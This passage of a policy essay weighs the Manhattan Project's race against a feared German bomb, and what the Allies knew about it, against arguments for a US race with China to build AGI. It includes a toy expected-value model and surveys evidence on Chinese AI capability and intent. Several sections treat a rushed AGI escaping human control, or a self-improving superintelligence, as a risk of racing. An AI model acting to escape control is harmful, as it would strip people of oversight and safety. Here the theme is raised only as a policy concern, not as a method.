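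The risk of losing control of AI is the difference that most damages the advocates' case. A race lowers the chance that a hostile power gets the technology first, but it may raise the chance that nobody can control the result, and a government has to weigh one against the other. In 1941 the risk of losing control hardly mattered. The bomb might fail, or kill people its makers had hoped to spare, but it would not choose its own targets, so even a small chance of a German bomb could justify a great effort. If a rushed AGI is likely to escape control, a rival's progress is no longer enough to justify a race, and racing could be a mistake even against an opponent who was certain to win.

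The argument also makes the critics' German history largely unnecessary. Tegmark would oppose the Commission's plan whether China had a huge AGI program or none. Belfield's demand for proof that a rival is racing implies that proof would change the answer, but it would not change Tegmark and Aguirre's.

The argument's strength depends on how likely loss of control is, and Tegmark overstates what experts agree on. He writes that an uncontrollable intelligence is the "almost inevitable" result of a race. His evidence includes a statement in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned that AI could cause human extinction. But those three presumably think the danger is manageable, since they kept building AI. Tegmark also accuses the Commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. The Commission's recommendation does not discuss control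 at all, which is a serious but different fault.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise. They distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or what people allow it to do, and they believe businesses and regulators can limit its power however capable it becomes. They and Tegmark both criticize a race to AGI, but their reasons conflict, so an opponent of the race cannot fully accept both. If AI advances gradually and stays under supervision, a runaway machine is unlikely and a country gains little by reaching AGI first. If AI can suddenly improve itself beyond anyone's control, getting there first would matter a great deal, though perhaps only because it would bring the loss of control sooner.

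The advocates' best answer is still Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead gives the leader time for safety. Tegmark replies that competition removes that time. The Manhattan Project did not slow down once it had no German rival, so Aschenbrenner's argument works only if somebody commits the leader in advance to using its lead for caution.

### Other lessons from the same project

Several writers keep the comparison but draw a different lesson from it. Jack Burnham and Annie Fixler argue in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) that the Trump administration has misread the history. They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, and they want the United States to win. They attribute the bomb more to decades of scientific culture than to three years of frantic work. The United States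 had an open scientific community, trusted allies such as Britain, and the ability to attract talented people whom the Nazis were driving out. They think China is now applying these lessons by focusing on talent and funding research steadily, while America is forgetting them.

In this version, Germany matters because of the scientists it lost. The evidence for that is good, since refugees set off both the American effort and the British work that changed Bush's mind. The argument also holds whether or not Germany was close to a bomb. Martin and Halina describe the same migration but treat it as a historical accident that no policy could repeat.

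The claim about money is weaker. Burnham and Fixler credit America's long habit of government spending on basic science, but private foundations paid for most uranium research as late as 1940. The "endless frontier" they invoke comes from the title of a 1945 report that Bush wrote to persuade the government to start funding science on a large scale in peacetime. That policy owed a good deal to the bomb's success, so it cannot have caused that success.

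*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws a lesson from the Cold War years after the Manhattan Project, when American nuclear researchers developed the first formal methods for judging how much risk a powerful technology may pose. They developed these methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and the paper objects that people now cite a supposed arms race with China as a reason to abandon them. An advocate of a crash program could accept this lesson and still support the race.

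Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws its lesson from the scientists, arguing that their considerable influence gave them a heavy moral and political responsibility. Martin and Halina are less hopeful. They see only one strong similarity between AI and the bomb, which is that technical experts have little say in how others use their work. They cite the Franck Report, in which Chicago physicists correctly predicted an arms race and unsuccessfully urged the government not to use the bomb in war.

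Li Yan directs technology and cybersecurity studies at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. Li's response to the Genesis Mission, *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), appeared within three weeks of Trump's order. Li accepts that combining data, computers and laboratories makes sense, but considers the Manhattan Project label little more than a political slogan. Li argues that the wartime project concentrated resources on one breakthrough in secret, whereas AI advances through constant small improvements in data, methods and computing. Knowledge, people and money now cross borders, and no country can keep a technology to itself. Li cites DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that did well despite American restrictions on chips, and lists practical obstacles for the Mission, such as cuts to federal research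 budgets, a strained power grid and the difficulty of getting agencies and companies to share data.

Most of Li's argument matches what American critics say and has the same strengths, though Li has an obvious interest in telling Americans that they cannot monopolize AI. Li is wrong to write that Trump's order acknowledges that American science lags behind China's, and says elsewhere in the same article that the order names no country.

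Li describes a competition over the whole range of AI technology, from research to industry, in which China is already at the front, and calls it a "protracted war" rather than a sprint. A Chinese official who wanted to calm American fears might have said that China was not competing. Li's account gives little support to American critics who hope China is not competing at all. It does not help the Commission much either, because a country that expects a long contest over industry may have no plan to reach AGI first.

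## Was racing reasonable on what was known at the time?

Germany's lack of a bomb program does not by itself show that the Allies were wrong to race, just as a house that never burns down does not show that insuring it was a mistake. Insurance makes sense if a fire is likely enough, and would be bad enough, to justify the premium. Whether the Allies' decision was reasonable likewise depends on what they could have known at the time and how much an error in either direction would have harmed them. But a false belief no longer excuses a policy once good evidence against it arrives, or when the people who hold it could easily check it and do not try.

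### The argument from possibility

The first careful case for racing is in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in Birmingham. They estimated that about a pound of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and that the bomb could explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably destroy the center of a big city. Physicists had previously thought a bomb would need tons of uranium-235, according to *Crucial Helpful Practically Nil*, a study of Britain's part in the bomb. The lower estimate made a weapon seem possible and gave the British more weight in their discussions with the Americans.

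Frisch and Peierls had no evidence of a German bomb, and they thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had realized what separated uranium could do. But all the relevant theory was in print, so they considered it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon. They believed a separation plant could be small enough to escape notice, and Britain might not find out in time. No shelter would protect a city, so "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Separating the uranium would take several months at best, so a government that waited until it knew Germany had a bomb would start too late. They concluded that Britain should begin production as soon as it could, even if it never meant to attack anyone with the bomb.

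The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* treats this as anticipating mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that two nuclear powers deter each other because neither would survive a war. Frisch and Peierls doubted that Britain could use the bomb, because the fallout would kill so many civilians.

Frisch and Peierls could argue from the mere possibility of a German bomb because they assumed that a bomb would be fairly cheap to build. They admitted that they could not estimate the cost reliably, but called it "certainly not prohibitive". Two years later the Americans knew that they would need enormous factories, which made it much more expensive to act on a possibility and meant that a German program would be harder to hide. By late 1942, then, a government needed better evidence of a German program than Frisch and Peierls had needed in 1940.

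Frisch and Peierls had suggested gathering information on the uranium mines under German control, recent German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented what they considered the best method of separating isotopes.

### The same reasoning about superintelligence

In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita asks why people at leading AI companies keep working toward a superintelligence that many of them think might destroy civilization. He finds several reasons in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, including the belief that nobody can stop science, the inability to feel that a disaster will really happen, and the belief that the enemy will build it. His first example of the last reason is Frisch and Peierls's memorandum. He finds these reasons "eerily similar" to what AI developers now say.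 He doesn't recommend this reasoning, but he expects that if superintelligence is feasible, people will very probably build it for some of the same reasons.

Tallarita discusses Frisch and Peierls alongside James Chadwick, who later led the British team on the Manhattan Project. Chadwick recalled realizing in the spring of 1941 that the bomb was inevitable, because other countries would soon have the same ideas and one of those countries would act on them. He started taking sleeping pills and was still taking them 28 years later.

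Frisch and Peierls feared Germany in particular, so better information about Germany could weaken their case. Chadwick thought some country was bound to build the bomb, and no intelligence about Germany could have proved him wrong. Similarly, others can check an AI developer's claim that China will get there first, but not the claim that somebody will, at least not in a way that would help a government decide when to stop.

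The counter-threat is the weakest step in the argument when it is applied to superintelligence. A British bomb could deter a German one because each government would control its own. Frisch and Peierls believed they knew how to control a bomb. They wrote that a piece of uranium-235 below the critical size was "absolutely safe", and that workers could transport a bomb in parts kept a few inches apart. A second superintelligence would protect its owners against the first only if they could control their own, and nobody has a comparably simple method for that.

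### What the Americans knew in 1941 and 1942

American newspapers were reporting on German uranium research before the US government had committed to building a bomb. *The Nazi Atomic Bomb* (Preston, 2016) cites a May 1940 report that every German scientist in the field had been ordered to drop all other work. In February 1941 the Los Angeles Times reported that Germans had found a way to concentrate explosive uranium, based on a technical paper that had reached California. It added that the discovery came too late to win the war.

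The fullest account of what American scientists believed is Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence. Vincent Houghton concludes that by the summer of 1942 their fear was reasonable, although it looks almost paranoid in hindsight. They had a good deal of information:

- Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, reached America in January 1940. He said that the Germans had forced him out and that almost everyone in the country who knew about atomic physics was now going in and out of his institute.
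- Germany had the Czechoslovak mines and, the Americans assumed, hundreds or even thousands of tons of Congolese uranium ore captured in Belgium.
- In December 1941 the chemist Harold Urey brought word from British sources that the Germans were using heavy hydrogen from Norway to make "heavy paraffin". Arthur Compton, who led the work in Chicago, thought that this could only be a moderator for a reactor.
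- Heisenberg had toured the United States in the summer of 1939 and turned down every university that offered him a post. Most of the colleagues who spoke to him decided that he was a nationalist who would help his country in the coming war.

Most of this was true, but it was evidence only of ability and interest. An observer would have expected to see Debye's crowded institute and the Norwegian heavy hydrogen whether Germany was building a bomb or, as was the case, doing reactor research with no plan for a weapon. The Americans were right to conclude that Germany had a serious uranium project, but they had very little evidence of which kind.

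The most alarming report was that Germany had achieved a chain reaction, which it never did. Leo Szilard reported that a friend, John Marshall, had told him this in September 1941. Marshall had heard it from a son of the German physicist Friedrich Dessauer, who had come from Switzerland. Szilard passed the story to Compton on 1 June 1942. Six weeks later Compton wrote to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in the American project, that "apparently reliable information" pointed to a working chain reaction in Germany. He guessed that it might have been running for two or three months.

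### Estimates made from American progress

With so little direct information, the scientists estimated German progress from their own. Urey told Vannevar Bush on 26 June 1942 that it was "unsafe to assume" the Germans had been less efficient than the Americans. The Germans had started a year earlier, and a separation plant would take the Americans two years, so he expected a German plant to be running by the summer of 1943. The physicist Eugene Wigner made a similar calculation and concluded that Germany would have enough material for at least one bomb by then. Houghton reconstructed this conclusion from other sources because Wigner's memorandum was still secret when he wrote. Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew about plutonium, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

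Urey's rule is sensible for someone preparing for the worst, but it is not an estimate of how likely the worst is. He and his colleagues were asking how soon Germany could have a bomb if it had made the same choices they had, started earlier and met no delays, and their answer was easy to mistake for a forecast.

The same habit helps to explain why the alarm peaked in 1942, when most of the evidence about Germany was already at least a year old. Over the previous winter and spring, Americans had improved their methods of separating uranium, lowered their estimate of the critical mass and raised the expected force of a bomb from about 600 tons of explosive to about 2,000. Each success made a German bomb seem more likely. This was partly reasonable, since if Americans could build a bomb, Germans might too, but American progress was not evidence that the German government had decided to try.

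Some of the fears were poorly thought out even by the standards of 1942. In July Compton warned Conant of a real danger that within a few months the Germans would drop bombs that spread radioactive material. Some scientists convinced themselves that Hitler would attack Chicago this way on Christmas Day, apparently without giving much thought to how German aircraft would reach the city. A few sent their families to the country.

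Bush wanted firmer evidence and hoped to locate German plants from the air by their need for cooling water and electricity. By late September he had given up, because Germany seemed to have enough spare power to run such a plant from the existing grid. The search could not have found the plants, so its failure was not evidence that there were none. Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe proposed that Weisskopf kidnap Heisenberg, who was due to lecture in Zurich that December. They had first thought of talking to him, but that would have revealed the American project. The military rejected the plan, and Weisskopf later called it "harebrained".

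On 15 December 1942 Bush reported to the vice president, the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff that "almost no real information is available" about German progress. He thought it entirely possible that Germany was six months or a year ahead because of its early start. Thirteen days later Roosevelt authorized the full-scale plants. The men behind the project's largest single commitment therefore knew they were guessing and had said so. That counts in their favor, but it also gave them a duty to find out more.

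### Groves and the sceptics in London

The scientists who had been running this effort were amateurs at intelligence, as some of them realized. But few professional spies could recognize important physics, and teaching them what to look for would have increased the risk that Germany learned of the American program. In the summer of 1943 the government put General Leslie Groves in charge of all atomic intelligence.

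According to the Nuclear Museum's account of the Alsos Mission, Groves held that unless the United States had positive knowledge to the contrary, it had to assume Germany was making a full effort. Many of his scientists believed the Germans might be as much as two years ahead, and he had no evidence to refute them. The dates that Urey, Wigner and Compton had given for a German bomb were now passing without one. This was evidence against the worst case, a German program as efficient as America's and well ahead of it, but not good evidence against a slower program. In August 1943 the committee overseeing the project was still warning that Germany might be first.

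British intelligence seems to have been less worried. Peter Watson writes in Military History Now that it thought the German work was still experimental. He attributes this view to the Norwegian reports on heavy water and to two men: Paul Rosbaud, a scientific editor in Germany who spied for Britain, and R. V. Jones, a physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry. Watson says that the British did not share this view with the Americans, and that doing so might have prevented the Manhattan Project.

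The second claim goes too far. Roosevelt had approved the move from experiments to production on 17 June 1942, and a few agents' reports probably would not have met Groves's demand for positive knowledge. Britain also later sent its own scientists to Los Alamos. But Bush's report of December 1942 would have been different if he had known what Watson says London knew, and it would have reached Roosevelt before the order for the plants. If Watson is right that nobody passed the information on, the Americans' fear was reasonable given what they knew, but greater than the Allies' combined knowledge justified.

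The fear persisted into 1944. For the Normandy landings in June, some American officers carried Geiger counters, and army doctors had instructions to watch for radiation sickness.

### The Strasbourg papers

The Allies gained positive knowledge of the German program in November 1944, when they took Strasbourg. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had been a professor at the university there, and Alsos hoped to find him and his colleagues. According to an article in Big Think, the captured scientists told their questioners nothing useful, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, read their papers and saw to his relief that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The papers also confirmed what Jones had already told him, that Heisenberg had moved his laboratories to Hechingen, in southwestern Germany.

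Big Think attributes the German failure to ignorance of how to refine uranium-235, but German scientists had tested ways of doing it.

These papers were much better evidence than anything the Americans had in 1942. The Germans had not expected an enemy to read them, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. More importantly, papers from a working bomb program would have looked very different. The heavy-water reports had not shown as clearly whether Germany had such a program.

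Houghton considers the operation a success because Groves's staff collected good information, interpreted it correctly and persuaded leaders who had believed for years in German superiority. By Groves's own rule, there was no longer a reason to assume the worst. Racing against Germany was defensible in 1942 but not by the end of 1944, when the project's supporters had to rely on their other reasons for continuing.

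Houghton's comparison with the Soviet Union is a warning against generalizing too much from the German false alarm. After the war the United States let its atomic intelligence organization fall apart because its leaders assumed they had plenty of time. Their consensus was that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before 1953. In September 1949 they discovered that it had already tested one. Within five years, American experts had overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb and underestimated the Soviet Union's, relying heavily both times on their own experience of building one.

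### A simple model

A small piece of arithmetic can show when a doubtful belief is enough to justify a race. The model is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Racing pays if

**p × q × L > C + d × D**

where

- p is the chance that the rival has a serious program;
- q is the amount by which racing cuts that rival's chance of being first;
- L is the loss if the rival is first;
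- C is the cost of racing;
- d is the added chance that racing causes a disaster of its own;
- D is the size of that disaster.

Suppose that L and D are both 100, that racing costs 1, and that it cuts the rival's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, for instance from 80 percent to 30 percent, so q is 0.5.

| p | d | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does racing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
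| 1% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 10% | 6% | 5 | 7 | No |

In the first case, racing is the right choice even though there is a 90 percent chance that the rival has no program. Someone who makes that choice will usually find out later that the rival had none, just as most people who insure their houses never have a fire.

The break-even value of p is the total cost divided by q × L. If racing adds no danger, it is 1/50, or 2 percent. If racing adds a 6 percent chance of disaster, it is 7/50, or 14 percent.

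This helps in judging the two rules that people have drawn from the German case. Groves wanted positive knowledge that Germany was not racing before he would relax. Haydn Belfield wants high confidence that a rival is racing before anyone joins in. Neither rule can be right in every case, because the amount of evidence a government needs depends on the stakes. Groves's rule is roughly right when a race is cheap and safe and defeat would be terrible, but Belfield's looks better as the race itself becomes more dangerous.

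### What the German case can teach

The main lesson is to keep revising p, the probability that the rival has a program. Suppose that a government starts at 10 percent, or odds of one to nine, and then captures papers that would be ten times as likely if the rival had no program. The odds fall to one to ninety and p to about 1.1 percent. Racing breaks even at 2 percent, so a single good find can reverse the decision. Even a weak clue, such as a report that is twice as likely if the program exists, raises p from 10 percent to 18 percent. That is enough to justify even the more dangerous race, so a government should be very careful about rumors that have passed through three or four people.

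Getting good information also costs much less than racing. In 1967 Heisenberg repeated a saying that the Americans had spent more on investigating the German project than the Germans had spent on it. Even if the Americans spent twice as much as the Germans, that would have been less than half of one percent of the Manhattan Project's cost.

The timing of the investigation matters because C should include only what remains to be spent. By December 1944 the Americans had already built most of Oak Ridge and Hanford. If C is 0.1 instead of 1, the break-even p falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and a tiny doubt about the rival is enough to justify finishing. A government that investigates the rival only when its own program is nearly complete will therefore find it easy to carry on.

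In his letter to Bush, Compton expected German bombs in 1943 and American ones in 1944. If he had been right, the United States would probably have come second however hard it tried, so q would have been close to zero. It would still have needed a bomb as a counter-threat, as Frisch and Peierls had argued, but that would have reduced the loss from coming second rather than won the race. In the model, news that a rival is far ahead can therefore be a reason to look for some other form of protection, though political speeches often treat it as a reason to race harder.

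### What it cannot teach

The German case is almost no help in estimating d for AI. The Strasbourg papers contain no evidence about whether people will be able to control a superintelligence, or how much more likely they are to lose control if they hurry. Yet d can decide whether racing is reasonable. Two officials who both see a 10 percent chance of a serious Chinese program will disagree about racing if one thinks it adds no danger and the other thinks it adds 6 percent, because in this example racing stops being worthwhile once d passes 4 percent. Even if the Chinese program were certain, racing would stop being worthwhile at 49 percent.

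The leaders of 1942 in effect set d at zero. That was a simplification even for the bomb, because their racing also brought forward the nuclear arms race.

The German case does not settle the value of L for AI either. A very high L is hard to dispute for Hitler with an atomic bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote after the war that Hitler would not have hesitated to use one against England. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a Chinese lead of a few months in AI to have much smaller consequences. If L is 10 instead of 100, racing at a p of 10 percent gains only 0.5 and costs 1, even if racing adds no danger.

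Because these numbers are invented, the model can show which disagreements matter but cannot settle them. It also assumes that p, a fact about the rival, is unaffected by what the other side does. Suppose that a race raises the chance of a serious rival program from 10 percent to 30 percent while cutting that rival's chance of winning from 80 percent to 30 percent. The expected loss from coming second then rises from 8 to 9, even before counting the cost of the race. This mattered less in 1942, because the Americans kept their program secret and Germany already had a uranium project.

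The war also removed choices that governments have in peacetime. From December 1941 the United States was fighting Germany, so American officials could not ask to inspect German laboratories or negotiate mutual limits with Hitler, and they had little doubt that he would use any weapon he got. The United States and China are not at war. An American president who fears a Chinese AI program can try to learn more about it or negotiate limits on it, so racing has to be weighed against those alternatives as well as against doing nothing.

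## Does China have the program that Americans fear?

By 1942 Germany had able physicists and leaders who knew that a bomb was conceivable, but no program to build one. If China is in the same position with AGI, the German precedent suggests that Americans may be racing alone. The Soviet Union after 1945, whose progress American experts underestimated, is the better comparison if China is in fact building AGI.

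People who say China is racing often merge three claims: that China has companies able to build very good AI, that its leaders want AGI, and that the state is running a crash program to get AGI first. At the end of 2026, the evidence for capable companies is very strong, the evidence about the leaders' aims is mixed, and there is very little public evidence of a crash program.

### What Garrison Lovely found in the Commission's report

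When the Commission proposed its AGI program in November 2024, Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely searched the Commission's report for evidence of this. The report, which has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race for it. Lovely found summaries of China's wish for an AI industry that could survive American restrictions, but remarkably little about its leaders' intentions.

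Lovely then turned to the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which Americans often quote for its goal of leading the world by 2030. The plan describes that goal in terms of industry and research, and sets a one-trillion-yuan target for the size of the AI industry, only slightly above ordinary market forecasts. A government that expected machines to do all human mental work would presumably have aimed higher.

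The Commission's report also contains mistakes. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI a closed model when it is a company. These errors are embarrassing but have no bearing on what China is doing. The report's lack of evidence that China is racing matters more. Lovely considers this lack "pretty convincing evidence in itself" that China is not. That would follow if the commissioners had searched hard, but only one of their six hearings dealt with emerging technologies. The 2017 plan is also a weak guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted seven years later, after ChatGPT had changed most governments' views of AI. Lovely accepts that official statements should be read skeptically and does not claim that China was definitely not racing.

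Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. The Commission came closest to answering a few months later, when Michael Kuiken gave an interview to Axios. The interview does not rebut Lovely, because Kuiken's argument for racing did not depend on proof of a Chinese program.

### The case that nobody is racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) deny that any race is under way. They define racing as developing advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else, so a country whose companies build excellent models to sell to customers is not racing.

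They give three reasons for thinking that neither side meets this standard: governments invest relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still move between leading laboratories and between countries, and developers release many of the best models for anyone to download. On China, they rely on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment and resources supported the idea that China was racing to AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that the existing race is mostly among American companies.

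Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing mainly because they think it would make catastrophe more likely, but one of their payoff tables shows why China's actions matter. Racing and holding back are each worth 3 points if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. A country that knew its rival would race regardless would have a reason to race too. The two philosophers decline to say what that country should do, because they think no government could be that certain.

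They returned to the question in October 2026 with a third author. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write, a little more guardedly, that China "does not yet appear bent" on racing to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This is good evidence that the American government isn't consistently racing, but it is irrelevant to whether the Chinese government is.

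### How far behind Chinese models are

American models have led the research organization Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, tested DeepSeek's V4 on nine benchmarks and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models.

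Then in July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat two of the best American models on some coding tests. Axios reacted with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

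Government testers were less impressed with Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes British and American tests in which it did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. CAISI cautioned that its cyber score for the model came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The new results fitted the British institute's earlier estimate that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

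By December the gap looked wider again. The AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth. The firm had changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. The same model had ranked fourth under the old tests. Qi thinks the new tests exposed a weakness that earlier benchmarks had missed.

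Other measures express the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a 2.7 percent gap from Stanford University's AI Index, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent. A few points can hide a large difference in ability when two models both score near the top of a test, so these figures don't necessarily mean the gap is smaller than seven months suggests.

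| Date | Source | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 | about 8 months |
| April 2026 | Stanford's AI Index, in Caixin Global | 2.7 percent |
| July 2026 | Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, on Kimi K3 | a couple of weeks |
| October 2026 | China Daily | about 3 percent |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, in Qi | 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 |

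Even the least favorable of these figures shows that China has very capable AI companies. This is much weaker evidence that the state has a program. Companies would want good models for their customers even without one, so in the simple model of racing, a strong Chinese AI model should raise the probability of a serious state program only modestly.

Some of this progress may also depend on American work. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training their models on American ones, a practice called distillation. It adds that analysts also credit the companies with making better use of limited computing power. A company that learns mainly by distillation can stay close behind the leader but will find it hard to reach AGI first.

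### Money and chips

A Chinese crash program would need an enormous number of chips. The four biggest American cloud companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The largest Chinese figure in circulation is the one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) that the Harrises cited, which the state-owned Bank of China announced. That is roughly half of what private investors put into American AI in a single year, according to the Stanford index. The trillion yuan is also a bank's promise to finance an industry, not a government budget for building AGI.

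Chinese developers cannot freely buy the best chips. The Biden administration's export controls were reportedly meant in part to secure an American lead in AGI, according to an article in The Wire China. Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, is still "way behind", according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). China does have plenty of electricity, and VandeHei cites a forecast that it will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years.

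Because chips are scarce in China, a crash program to build AGI would have to take them from ordinary companies, and the companies would notice. The shortage doesn't show that Chinese leaders are uninterested in AGI.

### What Chinese leaders say they want

China's current Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as its predecessor, and has a chapter on computing power. According to VandeHei, the main goal is to bring AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030. Xi Jinping had already told the Politburo in April 2025 to stress self-reliance and practical applications. Like VandeHei, Campbell (2026), in *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*, contrasts America's pursuit of breakthroughs with China's bet on widespread use.

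Enthusiasm for AI is not unusual in a Chinese plan. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places it in a long history of Chinese rulers treating science as a main way to develop the country and build the state.

These documents are good evidence that adoption is a priority, but they do not rule out an interest in AGI, because a government can want both. VandeHei also writes that Washington and Beijing both believe the country with the most powerful AI will hold power and win the coming decades. A leader who believes this has a strong reason to want AGI.

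The Chinese Communist Party has its own fears about AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who runs China's main spy agency, warned publicly that others could use AI for "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political security. Party leaders who worry about losing control of public opinion might be slow to let anyone build a system more capable than they are, or they might equally decide that they must own one before anyone else does.

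Some Chinese companies say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named it as his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path beyond it to superintelligence. But a company can pursue AGI without a national plan to build it. OpenAI has done so since its founding, and the American government still has no program to build AGI.

An article in American Affairs objects that Americans judge this contest by their own standards, such as benchmarks and forecasts of AGI. China became an industrial rival by selling good-enough products very cheaply, and could do the same with AI. If so, the United States might lose a great deal to a country that never tried to build AGI, and winning a race to AGI would not prevent that loss.

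### A crash program for chip-making machines

China does have one effort that closely resembles the Manhattan Project, but it is meant to produce chips. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML has ever sold these machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a working prototype of such a machine early that year.

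The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes. According to state media, Ding Xuexiang, a close ally of Xi, leads the wider chip strategy. Recruits from ASML received identity cards in false names. Huawei's chip teams often sleep at work and know little of what other teams are doing. People familiar with the Shenzhen project compared it to the Manhattan Project, and one of them said China wanted the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains".

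By December 2025 the prototype could generate the light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from a prototype to commercial chips, though a later developer can learn from a machine that already works.

Later reports suggest slow progress. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation that found the leading Chinese lithography machine depends on lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML. In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source and promised commercial use within three to five years. The experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable machine within a decade.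 One thought such announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

The Shenzhen project shows what the Chinese state does when it wants a technology badly enough, and no public report describes anything similar for AGI. Germany made that kind of effort for the V-2 rocket but not for its uranium work. Unlike the V-2, however, the Shenzhen project could help the program that Americans fear, because advanced chips would remove a main obstacle to it.

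The project also shows that China can keep a very large effort out of the news. Its recruitment drive began in 2019, and the prototype had been running for most of a year before Reuters reported it. The lack of public reports about an AGI program is therefore weaker evidence against one than it seems.

### Earlier American misjudgments

American estimates of Chinese AI have been wrong in both directions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI was lobbying for a larger Pentagon AI budget at the time. Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress.

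There are also examples of rapid Chinese progress. The German broadcaster DW notes that China quickly went from being up to five years behind to trailing by a few months. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, although the Shenzhen prototype already existed. He may still be right about a machine that can mass-produce chips.

After Kimi K3, opinion shifted from an American lead of six to twelve months to no lead, and by December the lead looked large again. These estimates did not show what the Chinese government had decided to do, and treating them as if they did was similar to a mistake American scientists made about Germany in 1942.

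### What would reveal a crash program

Outsiders can learn more about China's AI models than they could about Germany's bomb program, so the German parallel fails on this point. The Alsos mission had to follow an army into Strasbourg to learn how far German physicists had got. Anyone can download the Chinese model Kimi K3, as Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) explains, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to test Chinese models and publish the results. American officials can therefore measure the ability of China's published models within weeks, but these tests do not reveal the Politburo's decisions or the ability of models that Chinese companies have not released.

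Hastings-Woodhouse would look for further clues in data centers' electricity use, the flow of smuggled chips and the movements of leading researchers. Electricity use shows how much computing is happening but not what it is for, so how China organizes its people and chips would be more revealing.

| Evidence | Would point to a crash program | Would count against one | Public record in late 2026 |
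|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Leading companies suddenly withhold their best models | They keep releasing them | Moonshot released Kimi K3 |
| Researchers | They disappear into closed sites | They travel and change employers freely | Officials have told AI leaders to avoid the United States |
| Money | The state pays for the largest training runs | Companies pay and expect to earn it back | A state bank has pledged one trillion yuan |
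| Chips | Officials pool them for one project | Companies compete for them | No report of a national pool |
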